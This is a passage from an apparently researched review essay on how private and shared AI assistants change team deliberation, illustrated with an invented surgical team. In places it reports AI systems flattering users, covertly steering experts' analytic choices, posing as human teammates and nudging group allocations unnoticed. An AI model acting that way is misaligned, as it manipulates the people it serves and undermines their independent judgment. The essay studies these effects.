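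The experiments differ in too many ways to compare every row directly, but two comparisons within individual experiments are more reliable. Huq and colleagues used the same model and private suggestions in both assisted conditions and changed only the instructions, which affected how mixed the groups became. Córdova and colleagues kept the assistant's tasks the same and changed who could see its messages, which made no difference to how many groups decided correctly. Together, these results suggest that what a team's assistants are instructed to do matters more than whether they are private.

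People who use a commercial assistant rarely choose its main instructions. Li and colleagues caution that their neutral chatbot doesn't represent off-the-shelf models, which developers build to answer questions. Ordinary chatbots already tend to side with their users, especially when given a user profile, so the surgeon's assistant might behave more like the stance-tuned suggestions than like the neutral questioner, though probably more mildly.

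No experiment appears to have compared how many errors professional teams catch when their assistants are tuned to each user's views and when they are not. *Working with Agentic ‘Teammates’* (2026) describes more than 20 teams at a technology company that used AI agents for five months. Each team shared one agent, which kept a memory of the team's work and which any member could call on in the group chat. The study therefore can't show what happens when each member gets a different answer in private.

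The missing experiment would need to be large. Suppose teams with untuned assistants catch 60% of planted errors and teams with tuned assistants catch 50%. If each team worked on one case, researchers would need nearly 400 teams in each condition to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference. For teams of three, that is more than 2,300 professionals. Researchers would need fewer teams if each worked through several simulated cases, but the experiment would still take much more work than recruiting volunteers for a half-hour chat.

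### Asking an assistant instead of a colleague

An assistant could also weaken a team by replacing conversations between its members. *The Cybernetic Teammate* (Dell'Acqua, Ayoubi and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence on whether AI can stand in for a colleague. In 2024, the researchers ran a one-day online workshop at Procter & Gamble, a consumer goods company, where 791 employees worked on real problems from their own business units, such as coming up with ideas for new products or packaging. They were randomly assigned to work alone or in pairs, with or without an assistant based on GPT-4. Each pair had one person from research and development and one from the commercial side.

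Experts rated the quality of each proposal without knowing how it had been produced. The researchers also looked at an earlier stage, when each person or pair came up with five ideas and chose one to develop. The table shows the difference in quality, in standard deviations, from people working alone without AI.

| | Quality of proposal | Chose their own best idea |
|---|---|---|
| Pair without AI | +0.24 | About 50% |
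| One person with AI | +0.37 | About 37% |
| Pair with AI | +0.39 | About 37% |

One person with AI did about as well as a pair without it, but a second person may still be worth having, more to judge ideas than to produce them. Pairs without AI were the best at recognizing their strongest idea, and what an anesthetist does for a surgeon is closer to judging a plan than to inventing new packaging.

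Dell'Acqua and colleagues suggest that people understand an idea less deeply when an AI has helped to develop it, and so find it harder to judge. This fits the results better than another of their explanations, that AI tends to affirm people's ideas where a human teammate would object. The evidence for that explanation is mixed. Pairs with AI still had a human teammate, but they were no better at choosing than individuals with AI. People who used AI were also 9.2 percentage points less likely than people working alone without AI to expect their proposals to place in the top 10%, whereas flattery should have made them more confident.

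Without the AI, research and development staff proposed more technical ideas and commercial staff proposed more commercial ones. This difference disappeared among individuals who used AI. That helps someone working alone, but two colleagues who both consult an AI before a meeting may bring fewer different ideas to it.

Han and Ren (2025), in *Why unequal AI access enhances team productivity*, found some support for keeping such differences. In their laboratory experiment with 60 two-person teams, teams did better and faster work when only one member had AI than when both or neither did. Their analysis linked the better quality to more negative exchanges between members, which went with more varied thinking. The experiment was small, and this kind of analysis can't establish that the negative exchanges caused the improvement.

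Neither experiment shows whether people with assistants stop consulting their colleagues, because the researchers decided who worked with whom. If they did, the harm would depend on how the assistant compares with the colleague it replaces. In the earlier calculation, a colleague stopped 72% of a surgeon's errors. If the surgeon took a third of all plans to an assistant instead, and the assistant caught only half of the errors in them, the share of errors stopped would fall to about 65%. If the surgeon consulted both about every plan and they missed errors independently, it would rise to 86%. An assistant that is worse than a colleague can therefore still help if people use it in addition to the colleague. This calculation leaves out what the colleague learns from being asked, such as that the patient fainted.

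### Messages that an assistant writes or passes on

People seem willing to let an assistant speak for them. In the sessions that Huq and colleagues ran with stance-tuned suggestions, 45% of the messages came from the AI, and participants sent about 96% of the suggestions they used without editing them. Compared with people who had no help, they wrote 24% fewer messages themselves but sent about 38% more in total.

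Group-aware suggestions made messages more positive in tone, including messages that participants wrote themselves. They may have been imitating the suggestions or responding to politer messages from others. Participants who sent many positive messages also tended to end up in groups with more varied views. Politeness appears to have helped keep people with different opinions together, but the evidence is correlational because the researchers didn't control what anyone sent.

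The softer wording could also hide what people thought. One participant who opposed stricter immigration rules was chatting with people of similar views and received a group-aware suggestion that began, "Balancing empathy with robust safety measures can address each group's needs." A supporter of stricter rules could have sent the same message. Huq and colleagues also ask whether a positive style might mask real disagreement in more consequential settings.

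Gentle wording may keep people in a chat they could otherwise leave, but a surgical team gains less from it, because the anesthetist and surgeon will be in the same operating room either way. The surgeon could still miss the point, as the captain of Flight 173 missed the hints about fuel.

An assistant might also carry messages between members, so that a nurse could report a concern without confronting anyone. In *Rethinking AI-Mediated Minority Support in Power-Imbalanced Group Decision-Making*, an AI reworded junior members' messages and posted them as its own, but the groups gave the messages less weight because they seemed to come from an AI.

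Another problem with relaying messages is that people may not tell the assistant the truth. *Designing AI-Mediated Communication in Teams* (Sinchaisri and Wang, 2026) examines this problem with a mathematical model of two managers, who each know their local conditions and have a private preference about how strongly to respond. An assistant gives them information about the overall project, collects a report from each and forwards both unchanged. Each manager then chooses an action, trying to stay close to their own preferred response without differing too much from the other manager's action.

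A manager in this situation can gain by exaggerating. Suppose one manager wants to increase output by 10 units and the other by 4, and each cares equally about getting their own way and matching the other. If they report honestly, in the model they choose 8 and 6. If the first manager claims to want 13 and the second believes it, the second moves up to 7. The first can then choose 8.5, which is 1.5 units from both the 10 they want and the second manager's choice, compared with 2 units from each under honest reporting.

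Members of a surgical team could face a similar temptation. An anesthetist who expects the surgeon to compromise might describe a moderate risk as severe, and the assistant would pass on the exaggeration unchanged. A surgeon who came to expect this would discount even honest warnings. The problem should be smaller in a team whose members all mainly want the patient to do well, because managers in the model exaggerate only when their aims differ.

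Sinchaisri and Wang point out that a human go-between with the same information could do everything their assistant does, so the problem doesn't come from using AI. In some cases, though, managers will report local facts truthfully if the assistant tells them about the overall project afterwards, but not if it tells them first. An assistant that collected a surgical team's concerns might therefore sometimes get more honest reports if it asked for them before showing anyone its own estimate of the risk.

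## Do assistants built on the same model make members err together?

Assistants tuned to different users may still tend toward the same answers because they run on the same model, so team members who each consult their own assistant may in effect be consulting a single source. How much harm this does depends on how closely people follow their assistants and how often those shared answers are right.

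### How strongly a lean steers experts

*Who's Aligned to Whom*, a randomized trial by Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin, reports that experts can follow an AI assistant's lean very closely. Its 50 participants were practitioners of causal inference, the branch of statistics that studies cause and effect. They analyzed data from a fictional farming cooperative and recommended whether to expand or end an advisory service for farms. They worked for about an hour with Claude Code, an AI agent that writes and runs code, according to KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026).

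*AI advice and expert judgment* (Turner, 2026) lists the four decisions involved in the analysis, each with two defensible options. For example, participants could measure crop yield per hectare or per unit of operating cost, and count every farm equally or give more weight to those that produced more. For each decision, a coin flip determined which option the agent would favor. The agent had hidden instructions to argue honestly and to give way if the data clearly supported the other option. Participants didn't know that it had been assigned an option to favor.

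Participants in the trial chose the agent's option 86% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance. Those who had already taken a side were 53 percentage points more likely to switch if the agent disagreed with them than if it agreed. Research experience and education did not reliably protect people from this influence, according to IT之家's *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026), a Chinese news report on the trial.

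The agent also had a random lean on the final recommendation, which moved recommendations by 17 points, a difference that could be chance. But its leans on the four earlier decisions predicted 82% of the recommendations, compared with 61% for always guessing the more common one. This analysis was exploratory, but the result is plausible because the cooperative's board wanted a productivity gain of about 3% to 4%, and a different choice of what to measure can move an estimate across that threshold. A colleague who questioned only the recommendation would miss the steps where the agent had the most influence.

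More than half of the participants rated the recommendation as more their own than the agent's. When they explained their choices, 77% repeated the agent's arguments, sometimes almost word for word, but only 15% mentioned the agent. Colleagues who heard these reasons would usually not have learned that an AI had supplied them. Anthropic's summary of the trial, *How AI agents shape experts’ judgment calls* (2026), describes the usual assumption that experts who hand work to an agent still make the decisions that matter. These participants did make the decisions, in the sense that they could have refused the recommendation.

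Both options were defensible, so following the agent was not a mistake, and an analyst with no strong preference might reasonably accept a good argument for either. Herdağdelen and colleagues could not tell whether participants were persuaded or just went along. They also registered their analysis plan only after the first 17 participants had started, as KIberblick points out. The agent had instructions to promote one side of every decision, so an ordinary assistant might steer people less. The agent's leans were unrelated to users' views, so the trial is evidence about leans rather than personalization.

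### Three analysts and one lean

Suppose three analysts work on the same question separately, and each follows their assistant's lean 86% of the time. The chance that they disagree then depends mainly on whether their assistants have the same lean:

| Assistants' leans | All three analysts agree | Analysts disagree |
|---|---|---|
| All the same | 64% | 36% |
| Two one way, one the other | 12% | 88% |

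If the analysts had no assistants and were equally likely to choose either option, they would disagree 75% of the time. When their assistants all favor the same option, they disagree about half as often. Their manager might take their agreement to mean the choice was obvious, when they agreed mostly because the office bought them all the same assistant.

Assistants that lean toward different options have the opposite effect, producing disagreement that isn't really the analysts' own. A two-to-one majority would then usually reflect how many assistants favored each option and be weak evidence of what the analysts know. The argument could still be useful. As in the pilot experiment, analysts who defend a mistaken or borrowed view might bring out new facts, as long as they look for them in the data and don't just ask their assistants for a reply.

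### When better answers make a worse team

In the experiment on thirty decisions, an ordinary chatbot brought people with opposite leanings closer together and slightly reduced their errors. Together, these two effects can make a team's combined judgment worse, even though each sounds like a benefit.

Suppose a patient's true risk of heart trouble during an operation is 20%. The surgeon estimates 5% and the anesthetist 35%. Both then consult assistants that put the risk at 10%, and both move their own estimates halfway toward that figure.

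| | Surgeon | Anesthetist | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 5% | 35% | 20% |
| After | 7.5% | 22.5% | 15% |

Both members are now closer to the truth, and the gap between them has halved. But their average, which was exactly right, is now five points too low, because their errors no longer cancel out. This can happen only if the members start on opposite sides of the truth. If they had estimated 2% and 6%, the same assistants would have improved both estimates and raised the average from 4% to 7%. So Conlon and Schwardmann's finding that individuals' errors shrank doesn't show whether a group's combined answer would improve.

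A similar trade-off arises when a team chooses between two options. In the jury theorem example, three members were each right 80% of the time, and their errors were independent. Suppose each member now has an assistant built on the same model, and the three assistants always give the same answer. Each member adopts that answer half the time and otherwise relies on their own judgment.

When the assistants are right, each member is right with probability 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.9, and the majority is right 97.2% of the time. When the assistants are wrong, each member is right with probability 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4, and the majority is right 35.2% of the time. If *q* is the assistants' accuracy, the majority's accuracy is 0.972*q* + 0.352(1 − *q*).

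| Assistants' accuracy | Each member is right | Majority is right | All three are wrong together |
|---|---|---|---|
| No assistants | 80% | 89.6% | 0.8% |
| 80% | 80% | 84.8% | 4.4% |
| 85% | 82.5% | 87.9% | 3.3% |
| 90% | 85% | 91.0% | 2.3% |
| 95% | 87.5% | 94.1% | 1.2% |
| 98% | 89% | 96.0% | 0.5% |

Assistants that are right 85% of the time make every member more accurate but the majority vote less accurate. The majority vote improves only if the assistants are right more than about 88% of the time, so being more accurate than the individual members isn't enough.

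The last column matters more to a surgical team, because nobody objects when all three members are wrong together. Assistants that are right 90% of the time make the majority slightly more accurate, but they also make it almost three times as common for all three members to be wrong. The assistants would have to be right about 97% of the time to make this rarer than it was without them. A hospital that tested an assistant only by whether it improved individual doctors' answers could miss this harm.

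These thresholds assume that members are good judges whose errors are independent to begin with. Where members often make mistakes, a shared source can be much better than three separate opinions. In the farming trial, for example, IT之家 reports that 55% of analyses done without AI had serious flaws in their methods or code, compared with 6% of those done with the agent. The median time also fell from 90 minutes to 65.

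If three analysts without AI made serious mistakes independently at that rate, at least two would do so 57% of the time, and all three would 17% of the time. With the agent, even if the three always made the same mistakes, all three analyses would be flawed only 6% of the time. For this kind of mistake, the lower error rate would outweigh the loss of independence. But the agent's advantage was in work that has right and wrong answers. On the four decisions where both options were defensible, it had no greater accuracy to make up for the loss of the analysts' own judgment.

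### Mistakes that different models share

A team might try to avoid a shared bias by using assistants from different companies. Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, tested how much that would help. GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro estimated the probability of "yes" for 568 questions with known answers from the forecasting website Metaculus. The three models' errors had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with the 0.1 to 0.3 that Spiro cites for human forecasters. All three models tended to overestimate the chance of "yes".

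A higher correlation between members' errors would make a large difference to a team that averages its members' estimates. With a correlation of 0.2, the average of three equally good forecasts has a typical error about 32% smaller than a single forecast's. With a correlation of 0.77, it is only about 8% smaller. If assistants raised the correlation from 0.2 to 0.77, each member's typical error would have to fall by about a quarter to keep the team's average as accurate as before.

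However, these figures probably overstate the gap between models and people. Spiro measured each error as the distance between a forecast and the outcome, counted as 0 or 1. Unsure forecasters tend to miss the same outcomes in the same direction, even if they have nothing in common. For instance, two people who answered 50% to every question would have perfectly correlated errors. The figures for people also come from other research, which may have used different kinds of questions.

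*Redundancy Is Not Independence* (Fadel, Fahs and colleagues, 2026) cites a study of more than 350 language models, which gave the same wrong answer far more often than chance would predict. The most accurate models did so most often. Buying assistants from several companies may therefore reduce shared errors without eliminating them.

Models can also give correct answers that leave a team with too few ideas. Kirsten, Krämer and Zafar (2026), in *On Epistemic Diversity in Large Language Models*, call this epistemic narrowness. When they asked leading models ten times to prove that there are infinitely many prime numbers, the models gave only Euclid's proof, although mathematicians know at least 200. If three members of a surgical team each asked their assistants what could go wrong in an operation, they might similarly get the same short list of real dangers, and any danger left off it would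 be missing from all three members' preparation.

Shared errors in models affect a team only if people adopt them. Spiro looked for signs of this in 179 Metaculus questions that were open both before and after the launch of ChatGPT in November 2022. The crowd's forecasts moved toward the models' forecasts, but they also moved toward the truth, which often lay in the same direction. After allowing for that, Spiro estimated that the models' influence moved the crowd's forecasts about 2% of the way toward the models' forecasts, which was not distinguishable from zero.

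This result is weak evidence that people resist the models' errors. The study had only about a 23% chance of detecting an effect as small as the one it estimated. The forecasters were also more accurate than the models, so they had little reason to defer. More importantly, Spiro compared forecasts from before November 2022 with the first ones made after the start of February 2023, before anyone could consult the models he tested. The farming trial is a better guide to what happens when professionals work closely with an agent, though it involved judgment calls instead of forecasts.

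Spiro also found that, before ChatGPT, the crowd's errors varied across topics in a similar way to the models' errors. This suggests the models learned biases people already had, although the comparison covered only five topics. If so, an assistant could be least helpful where a team most needs it, because it would tend to confirm mistakes its members were already likely to share.

### Do user profiles keep the answers different?

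Personalization could protect a team from a shared bias if the assistants' answers reflected what makes each user different. The evidence from Habermolt, a public website where AI agents debate on behalf of their users, is discouraging. *HABERMOLT* (Low, Duys and colleagues, 2026) describes how each agent interviews its user and stores the user's views. The agent can then write opinions on new topics without consulting the user again.

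Low and colleagues scored how similar the opinions within each debate were, with identical texts scoring 1. Opinions that agents wrote from memory averaged 0.745, while those they wrote after interviewing their users about the topic were more varied, at 0.649. In one debate, 36 of 54 opinions written from memory began with the same phrase, "Technical safety governance is". Agents with longer profiles did not write more distinctive opinions. Agents hosted outside the website probably ran on a wider range of models, and their opinions scored 0.747.

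The measure is imperfect because two texts can use similar words and reach different conclusions, and people who join a website like this may really agree about a lot. Only 33 of the opinions came from interviews about the topic, and those users may have had unusually clear views. Still, the users' views do not easily explain the identical openings. Ticong (2026), in *AI Chatbots Could Be Making Personal Expression Less Personal*, reports similar findings from other research, where asking a model to write as different personas did not fully restore the variety of human writing.

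A likely explanation is that a general profile rarely covers the specific question, so the model gives its usual answer. In the invented surgical case, none of the three profiles covers how worrying it is when a 74-year-old faints at home. If the model tends to treat a single faint as minor, any of the three who asked would probably get that answer. The assistants could give opposite advice about keyhole surgery while making the same mistake about the patient's heart, and the disagreement might make the team too confident that it had considered everything.

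Where a profile contains a relevant view, it can outweigh a model's lean. In Wang and colleagues' experiment, reversing the preference in a profile reversed almost all the replies. This is the best argument for personalization in a team. An untuned assistant with a lean toward operating might talk the anesthetist out of a doubt that came from years of watching patients like this one. A tuned assistant would be more likely to preserve that doubt until the briefing, even if it did so by flattering the anesthetist. It would also preserve the surgeon's overconfidence, but the team would still have a disagreement to discuss.

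Answers can vary without personalization too. Gao and Xiao (2026), in *Nonstandard Errors in AI Agents*, gave 150 Claude Code agents the same stock-market data and six hypotheses. The agents often chose different measures, such as the number of shares traded or their value. But agents running on Sonnet 4.6 differed consistently in their methods from those running on Opus 4.6. A model therefore favors some methods without always choosing them, and two colleagues who ask it the same question may get different answers by chance. But different methods don't always lead to different conclusions. Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues (2026), in *AI Coding Agents in Social Science*, ran coding agents repeatedly on a question about immigration and describe them as diverse in their methods but consistent in their results.

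### Assistants that talk to each other

Team members' assistants might one day confer before the members do, for example to prepare a joint summary for the 7:30 briefing. Fadel and colleagues tested what happens to differences of opinion when AI agents talk to each other. They gave 25 agents different roles and opinions on a contested topic, with equal numbers for and against, and had them discuss it for ten rounds. In a parallel run, the same agents worked alone, and each saw only what it had written earlier. The researchers repeated this with four topics, three small language models and several patterns of who could read whose messages.

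The groups ended with less variety of opinion than the solo agents in 98 of 108 comparisons. They usually became more extreme instead of settling on a compromise, and in 53 runs every agent that still had a position ended on the same side. Three sets of instructions designed to protect minority views mostly delayed the loss of variety by about one round.

The solo agents also lost 44% of the variation in their opinions on average, despite having no contact. This may be more relevant to private assistants. An assistant that repeatedly rewrites its notes about a user could gradually replace the user's unusual opinions with more typical ones, and a colleague's assistant running on the same model could do the same to the colleague's opinions. This is a guess, because the agents argued about a topic and did not maintain a profile of a real person.

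Groups of agents can even develop a preference that none of them had alone. NERDS (2026), a research group at the IT University of Copenhagen, describes an experiment in which randomly paired agents each chose a word and earned a reward if their choices matched. Some groups reliably settled on one of two words even though the individual agents had been neutral between them, and some settled on a word their members had disfavored. Testing a single assistant would therefore not reveal what several would agree on. But these agents earned rewards for matching, whereas assistants preparing a surgical briefing could be instructed to list every disagreement. Neither experiment included people, who could notice if a joint summary left out their concern and could add it back.

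## Can an AI voice dissent, or help a lone dissenter?

In the early 1950s, the psychologist Solomon Asch tested whether people would contradict what they could plainly see when everyone around them got an easy question wrong. A student sat in a group of seven to nine, and each person said aloud which of three lines was as long as a fourth. The others were secretly working for Asch, and on 12 of the 18 rounds they gave the same wrong answer. The student answered after most of them had spoken.

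Asch gives results for 123 students in *Opinions and Social Pressure* (1955). People who judged the lines without group pressure made mistakes less than 1% of the time. Students facing a unanimous majority gave a wrong answer 36.8% of the time, although about a quarter of them never gave in. Asch then varied how the others behaved:

| What the others did | Students' wrong answers |
|---|---|
| Two people gave the wrong answer | 13.6% |
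| Three people gave the wrong answer | 31.8% |
| A larger group all gave the wrong answer | 36.8% |
| The same, except for one ally who answered correctly | About a quarter as many as without the ally |
| The same, except for one dissenter whose answer was even further off | 9% |

One ally removed about three-quarters of the errors. A dissenter who was more wrong than the majority helped about as much, so the students apparently needed only to hear someone else disagree with the majority, even if that person didn't confirm the right answer.

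### A private assistant as the ally

The anesthetist in the invented surgical case faces a surgeon who wants to operate and a nurse who trusts the surgeon. An assistant that tends to agree with its user would tell the anesthetist that it is reasonable to worry about the patient's heart. Sycophancy might therefore help the person who most needs support, and if Asch's results carry over, that support might help even when the assistant gives poor cardiology advice.

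One objection is that the assistant isn't in the room. Asch's ally disagreed aloud in front of the majority, while the assistant gives its support privately the evening before. In one version of Asch's experiment, the ally answered correctly for a while and then left, saying he had an appointment. The students made more errors after he left, but fewer than students whose ally stayed and switched to the majority's answers. The effect of support can therefore last at least a few minutes after the supporter leaves. The students whose ally switched gave in about as often as if they had never had one. An assistant that backs down when the anesthetist mentions the surgeon's reasons might help just as little.

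The surgeon would also have an ally. In Asch's experiment, only the dissenter got support. In a hospital where everyone has an agreeable assistant, the surgeon arrives more certain and the nurse more trusting, so both may be less willing to listen to the anesthetist, even if the anesthetist is more willing to speak.

The anesthetist may also discount the support as flattery. Asch's ally answered before the student did, so he could not have been agreeing just to please him. A personalized assistant has usually received or inferred its user's opinion before it answers, and Conlon and Schwardmann think that people take this into account. The support might therefore leave the anesthetist no more confident than before.

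### One junior, three seniors and an AI

Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) came closest to testing an AI ally in a group with ranks. In *Investigating LLM-Powered Dissenting Minority Support in Power-Imbalanced Group Decision-Making*, they divided 96 Korean adults into 24 groups, each with three "seniors" and one "junior". They chose three seniors because earlier research, including Asch's, had found that pressure to conform grows until about three people oppose someone and then levels off.

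In an anonymous text chat, the groups spent 20 minutes discussing whom to promote to team leader and another 20 discussing which contractor to hire. The instructions gave the seniors reason to prefer a safe option and the junior reason to prefer an ambitious one. The seniors also decided whether the junior deserved a bonus, so the junior risked losing it by disagreeing. In the end, everyone received the same pay.

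Every group made one decision without AI and another with an agent based on GPT-4o, which challenged the majority's view after every eight messages, usually with a gentle question. In half the groups, the junior could also privately send the agent an objection, which it reworded and posted as its own. The seniors didn't know about this channel, so they couldn't tell which of the agent's posts came from the junior.

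The table shows the juniors' average scores. All but the last row are on seven-point scales.

| | No AI | AI argued against the majority | AI also relayed the junior's objections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychological safety | 4.25 | 4.08 | 3.17 |
| Feeling marginalized | 3.46 | 2.92 | 4.42 |
| Satisfaction with the process | 3.79 | 4.92 | 2.92 |
| Characters typed | 578 | 535 | 709 |

Juniors felt more satisfied and less marginalized when the AI made its own counterarguments, but they didn't feel safer. One junior described something like Asch's ally effect: "I felt like I wasn't the only one who stood out". The relay made juniors feel less safe, more marginalized and less influential than having no AI did.

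The evidence is weak for Lee and colleagues' claim that the relay increased participation. Juniors typed about 23% more text but did not send more messages, and the increase in text was no longer statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. The seniors' scores hardly changed in either condition.

Juniors didn't often get their way either. The groups' decisions matched the seniors' preferences about 80% of the time, and Lee and colleagues say most groups still chose what the seniors preferred when they had AI support. Neither decision had a right answer, so the experiment can't show whether the AI helped anyone catch an error.

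Interviews suggest why the relay failed. One senior said, "It's an AI, so I just kind of ignored it." Juniors lost nothing when seniors ignored the AI's own question, but a junior whose relayed objection was ignored had to watch colleagues dismiss the idea, unaware of whose it was. Juniors also had to write private messages while following the discussion, then wait for the AI's next turn. One complained that the AI had made the idea sound too formal. An anesthetist using such a channel could watch the surgeon scroll past a warning about the patient's heart, and then have to decide whether to repeat it in person.

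Seniors also noticed that the AI's position changed when the group's did. An agent that always opposes the majority has to change sides when the majority does. By contrast, Asch's ally gave the correct answer every time, so a student could rely on him.

*Conversational Agents as Catalysts for Critical Thinking* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2025) had already reported on 12 groups with an AI that argued against the majority. The mean and spread of juniors' psychological safety scores with the AI are the same as in the 2026 paper, so the two papers apparently cover the same groups and don't independently confirm each other. The juniors' mean score rose from 3.67 without the AI to 4.08 with it, a difference that could be due to chance. Both seniors and juniors were more satisfied with the process and the outcome when they had the AI. One senior found the AI useful as a trigger at first but increasingly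 ignored it.

These results are tentative because only 12 juniors used each version. Lee and colleagues note that they could have added a second human junior instead of an AI. That comparison would show how much of Asch's effect remains when the ally is a machine.

People may also think less of a human ally whom an AI has prompted. In *Supporting Allyship in Virtual Collaboration with Artificial Intelligence* (2026), participants discussed scenarios in which AI helped colleagues support a disabled teammate. One thought the support might seem to come "from an inauthentic place" if the teammate learned that an AI had prompted it. Another worried that people who let an AI say uncomfortable things for them might unintentionally get used to not asking questions without it. The participants were reacting to imagined situations, but the second worry applies directly to a junior anesthetist, who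 will one day have to object during an operation with no time to consult an AI.

### An AI that openly challenges people

An AI can also challenge a group without representing anyone in it. Chiang, Lu and colleagues tested this in *Enhancing AI-Assisted Group Decision Making through LLM-Powered Devil's Advocate* (2024). Groups made risk predictions with recommendations from one AI model, while a language model played devil's advocate. Some versions argued against the group's majority and others against the model's recommendation. The promising results came from the versions that argued against the recommendation, which helped groups judge when to rely on it.

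People may find it easier to doubt a machine than themselves. If so, an AI devil's advocate would be more effective at challenging an answer that three assistants had given than a plan the surgeon had defended for a week. The surgeon may also see no reason to defer to the AI. Students in *Exploring AI-Supported Disciplinary Mediation in Student Project Teams' Text-Based Communication* thought an AI could raise challenges without a human member's "interpersonal baggage", but they gave its judgment less weight because, like an outside consultant, it would not be responsible for the decision.

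Han and Martelaro (2026), in *Enacting Constructive Conflicts with AI Agents to Enhance Reconsideration*, tested a deliberately combative AI on 45 design students who worked alone. The students redesigned a city website for reporting problems such as potholes, then revised their designs after a 15-minute break for reflection. A third only reviewed their own work, a third read a guide to thinking through conflicts between the people affected, and the rest received eight objections from an AI, written from the standpoint of people such as city staff or residents without smartphones.

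| | Reviewed own work | Read the guide | Faced the AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ideas added | 2.13 | 0.80 | 1.27 |
| Ideas edited | 0.53 | 1.60 | 1.93 |
| Reconsidered what makes a design effective (1–7) | 4.00 | 5.47 | 5.47 |
| Activity changed their design thinking (1–7) | 3.60 | 4.13 | 5.33 |

The guide achieved much of what the AI did. Both led to more editing than unaided review, and the difference between them was too small to be reliable. The AI's advantage may have been that its objections were specific. For example, one student proposed a chatbot to answer all questions online. After the AI objected that some older people don't use computers or smartphones, the student changed the chatbot to pass people on to the city's call center. By contrast, some students who read the guide became so worried about possible objections that they added nothing.

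The students could also choose what the AI challenged. Before the second round of objections, they could move ideas into a frame marked as settled, and 11 of the 15 did so to protect ideas they already had. One student protected a whole principle, "prioritize efficiency". A surgeon with the same option might protect the decision to operate and invite criticism only of the details, much as President Johnson's advisers tolerated doubters who didn't question the basic assumptions.

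Several students said they felt more confident because their ideas had been "tested" against the AI. Han and Martelaro warn that objections made up by an AI can't replace those of real users. The experiment measured edits and the students' own ratings, but not whether the designs improved.

### Contrarians who passed as people

If people ignore an AI because it is an AI, hiding what it is should make its objections more effective. In *The Social Blindspot in Human–AI Collaboration*, Yan, Han and colleagues (2025) put 905 people into teams of three for a ten-minute text chat. Some teams were all human, while others secretly included one or two AI members with either a supportive or a contrarian manner. Participants correctly identified only 31% of their AI teammates and mistook 28% of their human ones for AI.

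Each team did one of three tasks: brainstorm a movie plot, debate whom a self-driving car should protect, or rank items salvaged from a plane crash by usefulness in extreme cold. Only the survival task had an expert answer. Participants did the task alone before and after the chat, so the researchers could measure how much each person improved. The table shows the significant differences from all-human teams, in standard deviations.

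| AI teammates | Psychological safety | Quality of discussion | Individual improvement on the survival task |
|---|---|---|---|
| One supportive | – | +0.59 | – |
| One contrarian | −0.67 | −0.86 | +0.85 |
| Two supportive | – | – | +0.62 |
| Two contrarian | −0.88 | – | – |

A single AI contrarian made people feel less safe and, according to raters who did not know which teams included AI, worsened the discussion. Yet people in those teams improved more on the survival task. Disagreement may have made them think harder, as research on human dissent would predict. But people with two supportive AI teammates also improved more, so the benefit may have come from the AI's knowledge. The survival task is well known, and the model may have learned good answers to it in training.

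The contrarian AI in Yan and colleagues' study lowered psychological safety, while the one that Lee and colleagues used did not. Lee's agent asked gentle questions and mostly challenged the seniors, so the junior had no reason to take the questions personally. Yan's agent challenged everyone and used more negative and moralizing language than the humans did. It was also scheduled to speak more often, with about 12 messages in ten minutes, compared with seven or eight in 20 minutes for Lee's agent. Yan and colleagues found that the contrarians' choice of words explained little of the drop in safety, so the constant opposition may have mattered more than the tone.

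Two supportive AI teammates did not make people feel safer than an all-human team did, which is some evidence against the idea that an AI ally would help a dissenter. However, their job was to encourage everyone and build consensus, not to back a lone dissenter against a majority.

A hospital could hardly use this method. Deceiving a surgical team about who is in the conversation would be unacceptable, and staff who found out might wonder whether other objections were real.

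### Getting people to share what they know

An AI can also try to bring out the members' own objections and facts. *Bringing Everyone to the Table* (Alsobay, Rothschild and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 281 groups of five in a hidden-profile task where they chose which of three fictional cities should host a sporting event. In some groups, GPT-4o posted every 90 seconds to encourage everyone to contribute and to keep track of the pros and cons. Other groups had a human facilitator, a written reminder to share information, or no help.

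The AI got groups to share more facts, mainly by drawing in the least active members. But neither the AI nor the human facilitator had a significant effect on which city the groups chose. The AI assistants that Córdova and colleagues tested did help groups choose correctly, perhaps because one member of each group already had reason to favor the best candidate. In Alsobay's groups, every member's facts favored the same wrong city. An AI that invites people to speak may do little to help a team if nobody on it has doubts yet.

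An AI that already has the missing information can do more. *How Can Teams Benefit From AI Team Members?* (Zercher, Jussupow and colleagues, 2025) studied 81 teams working on a hidden-profile task. Teams with an AI member that had all the relevant information made more accurate decisions than all-human teams. Teams whose AI had only part of it did not, which the researchers attribute partly to mistrust. A surgical team's AI would usually have only part of the information too, since it might have the patient's records but not what the patient told a nurse in passing.

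People may like an AI facilitator even when it achieves little. *Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation* (Parisi, Thain and colleagues, 2026) reports two studies for Google DeepMind in which 879 people, in groups of three, divided real money among charities. The first study compared three leading models as facilitators, and the second compared several styles of facilitation with no facilitation. AI facilitation did not significantly improve consensus in either study. Participants still preferred it, mostly because they found it inclusive. However, neither their survey answers nor the transcripts showed that participation had become more equal.

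The facilitators also moved some charities' shares by up to 5.5 percentage points, and people reported more trust in the process under the same conditions. The null result on consensus is weak evidence about whether an AI could help a surgical team find a mistake, because reaching consensus isn't the same as catching errors. The steering is more worrying, because a team could feel that its AI had made sure everyone was heard when the AI had actually moved them toward its own bias.

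### What happens to the human conversation

An AI that takes part in a discussion can crowd out exchanges between people. Nixon and colleagues found in *The social cost of an AI teammate* (2026) that an AI teammate talked the most, added the least new information and left the human members less responsive to each other. In a team that relies on one member picking up another's hint, that harm could outweigh the benefit of the AI's objections.

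Related experiments show parts of the same pattern. In *Read the Room or Lead the Room* (2025), a GPT-4 teammate often took over the planning and drove the group's decision while staying socially detached. *Measuring Inclusion in Interaction* (2026) found that members of teams with an AI took turns about as evenly as those in human teams, but differed more in how much they said. In *Perception of an AI Teammate in an Embodied Control Task* (2025), human-only teams talked more than teams with an AI as the task got harder, which is when a cockpit crew most needs to talk.

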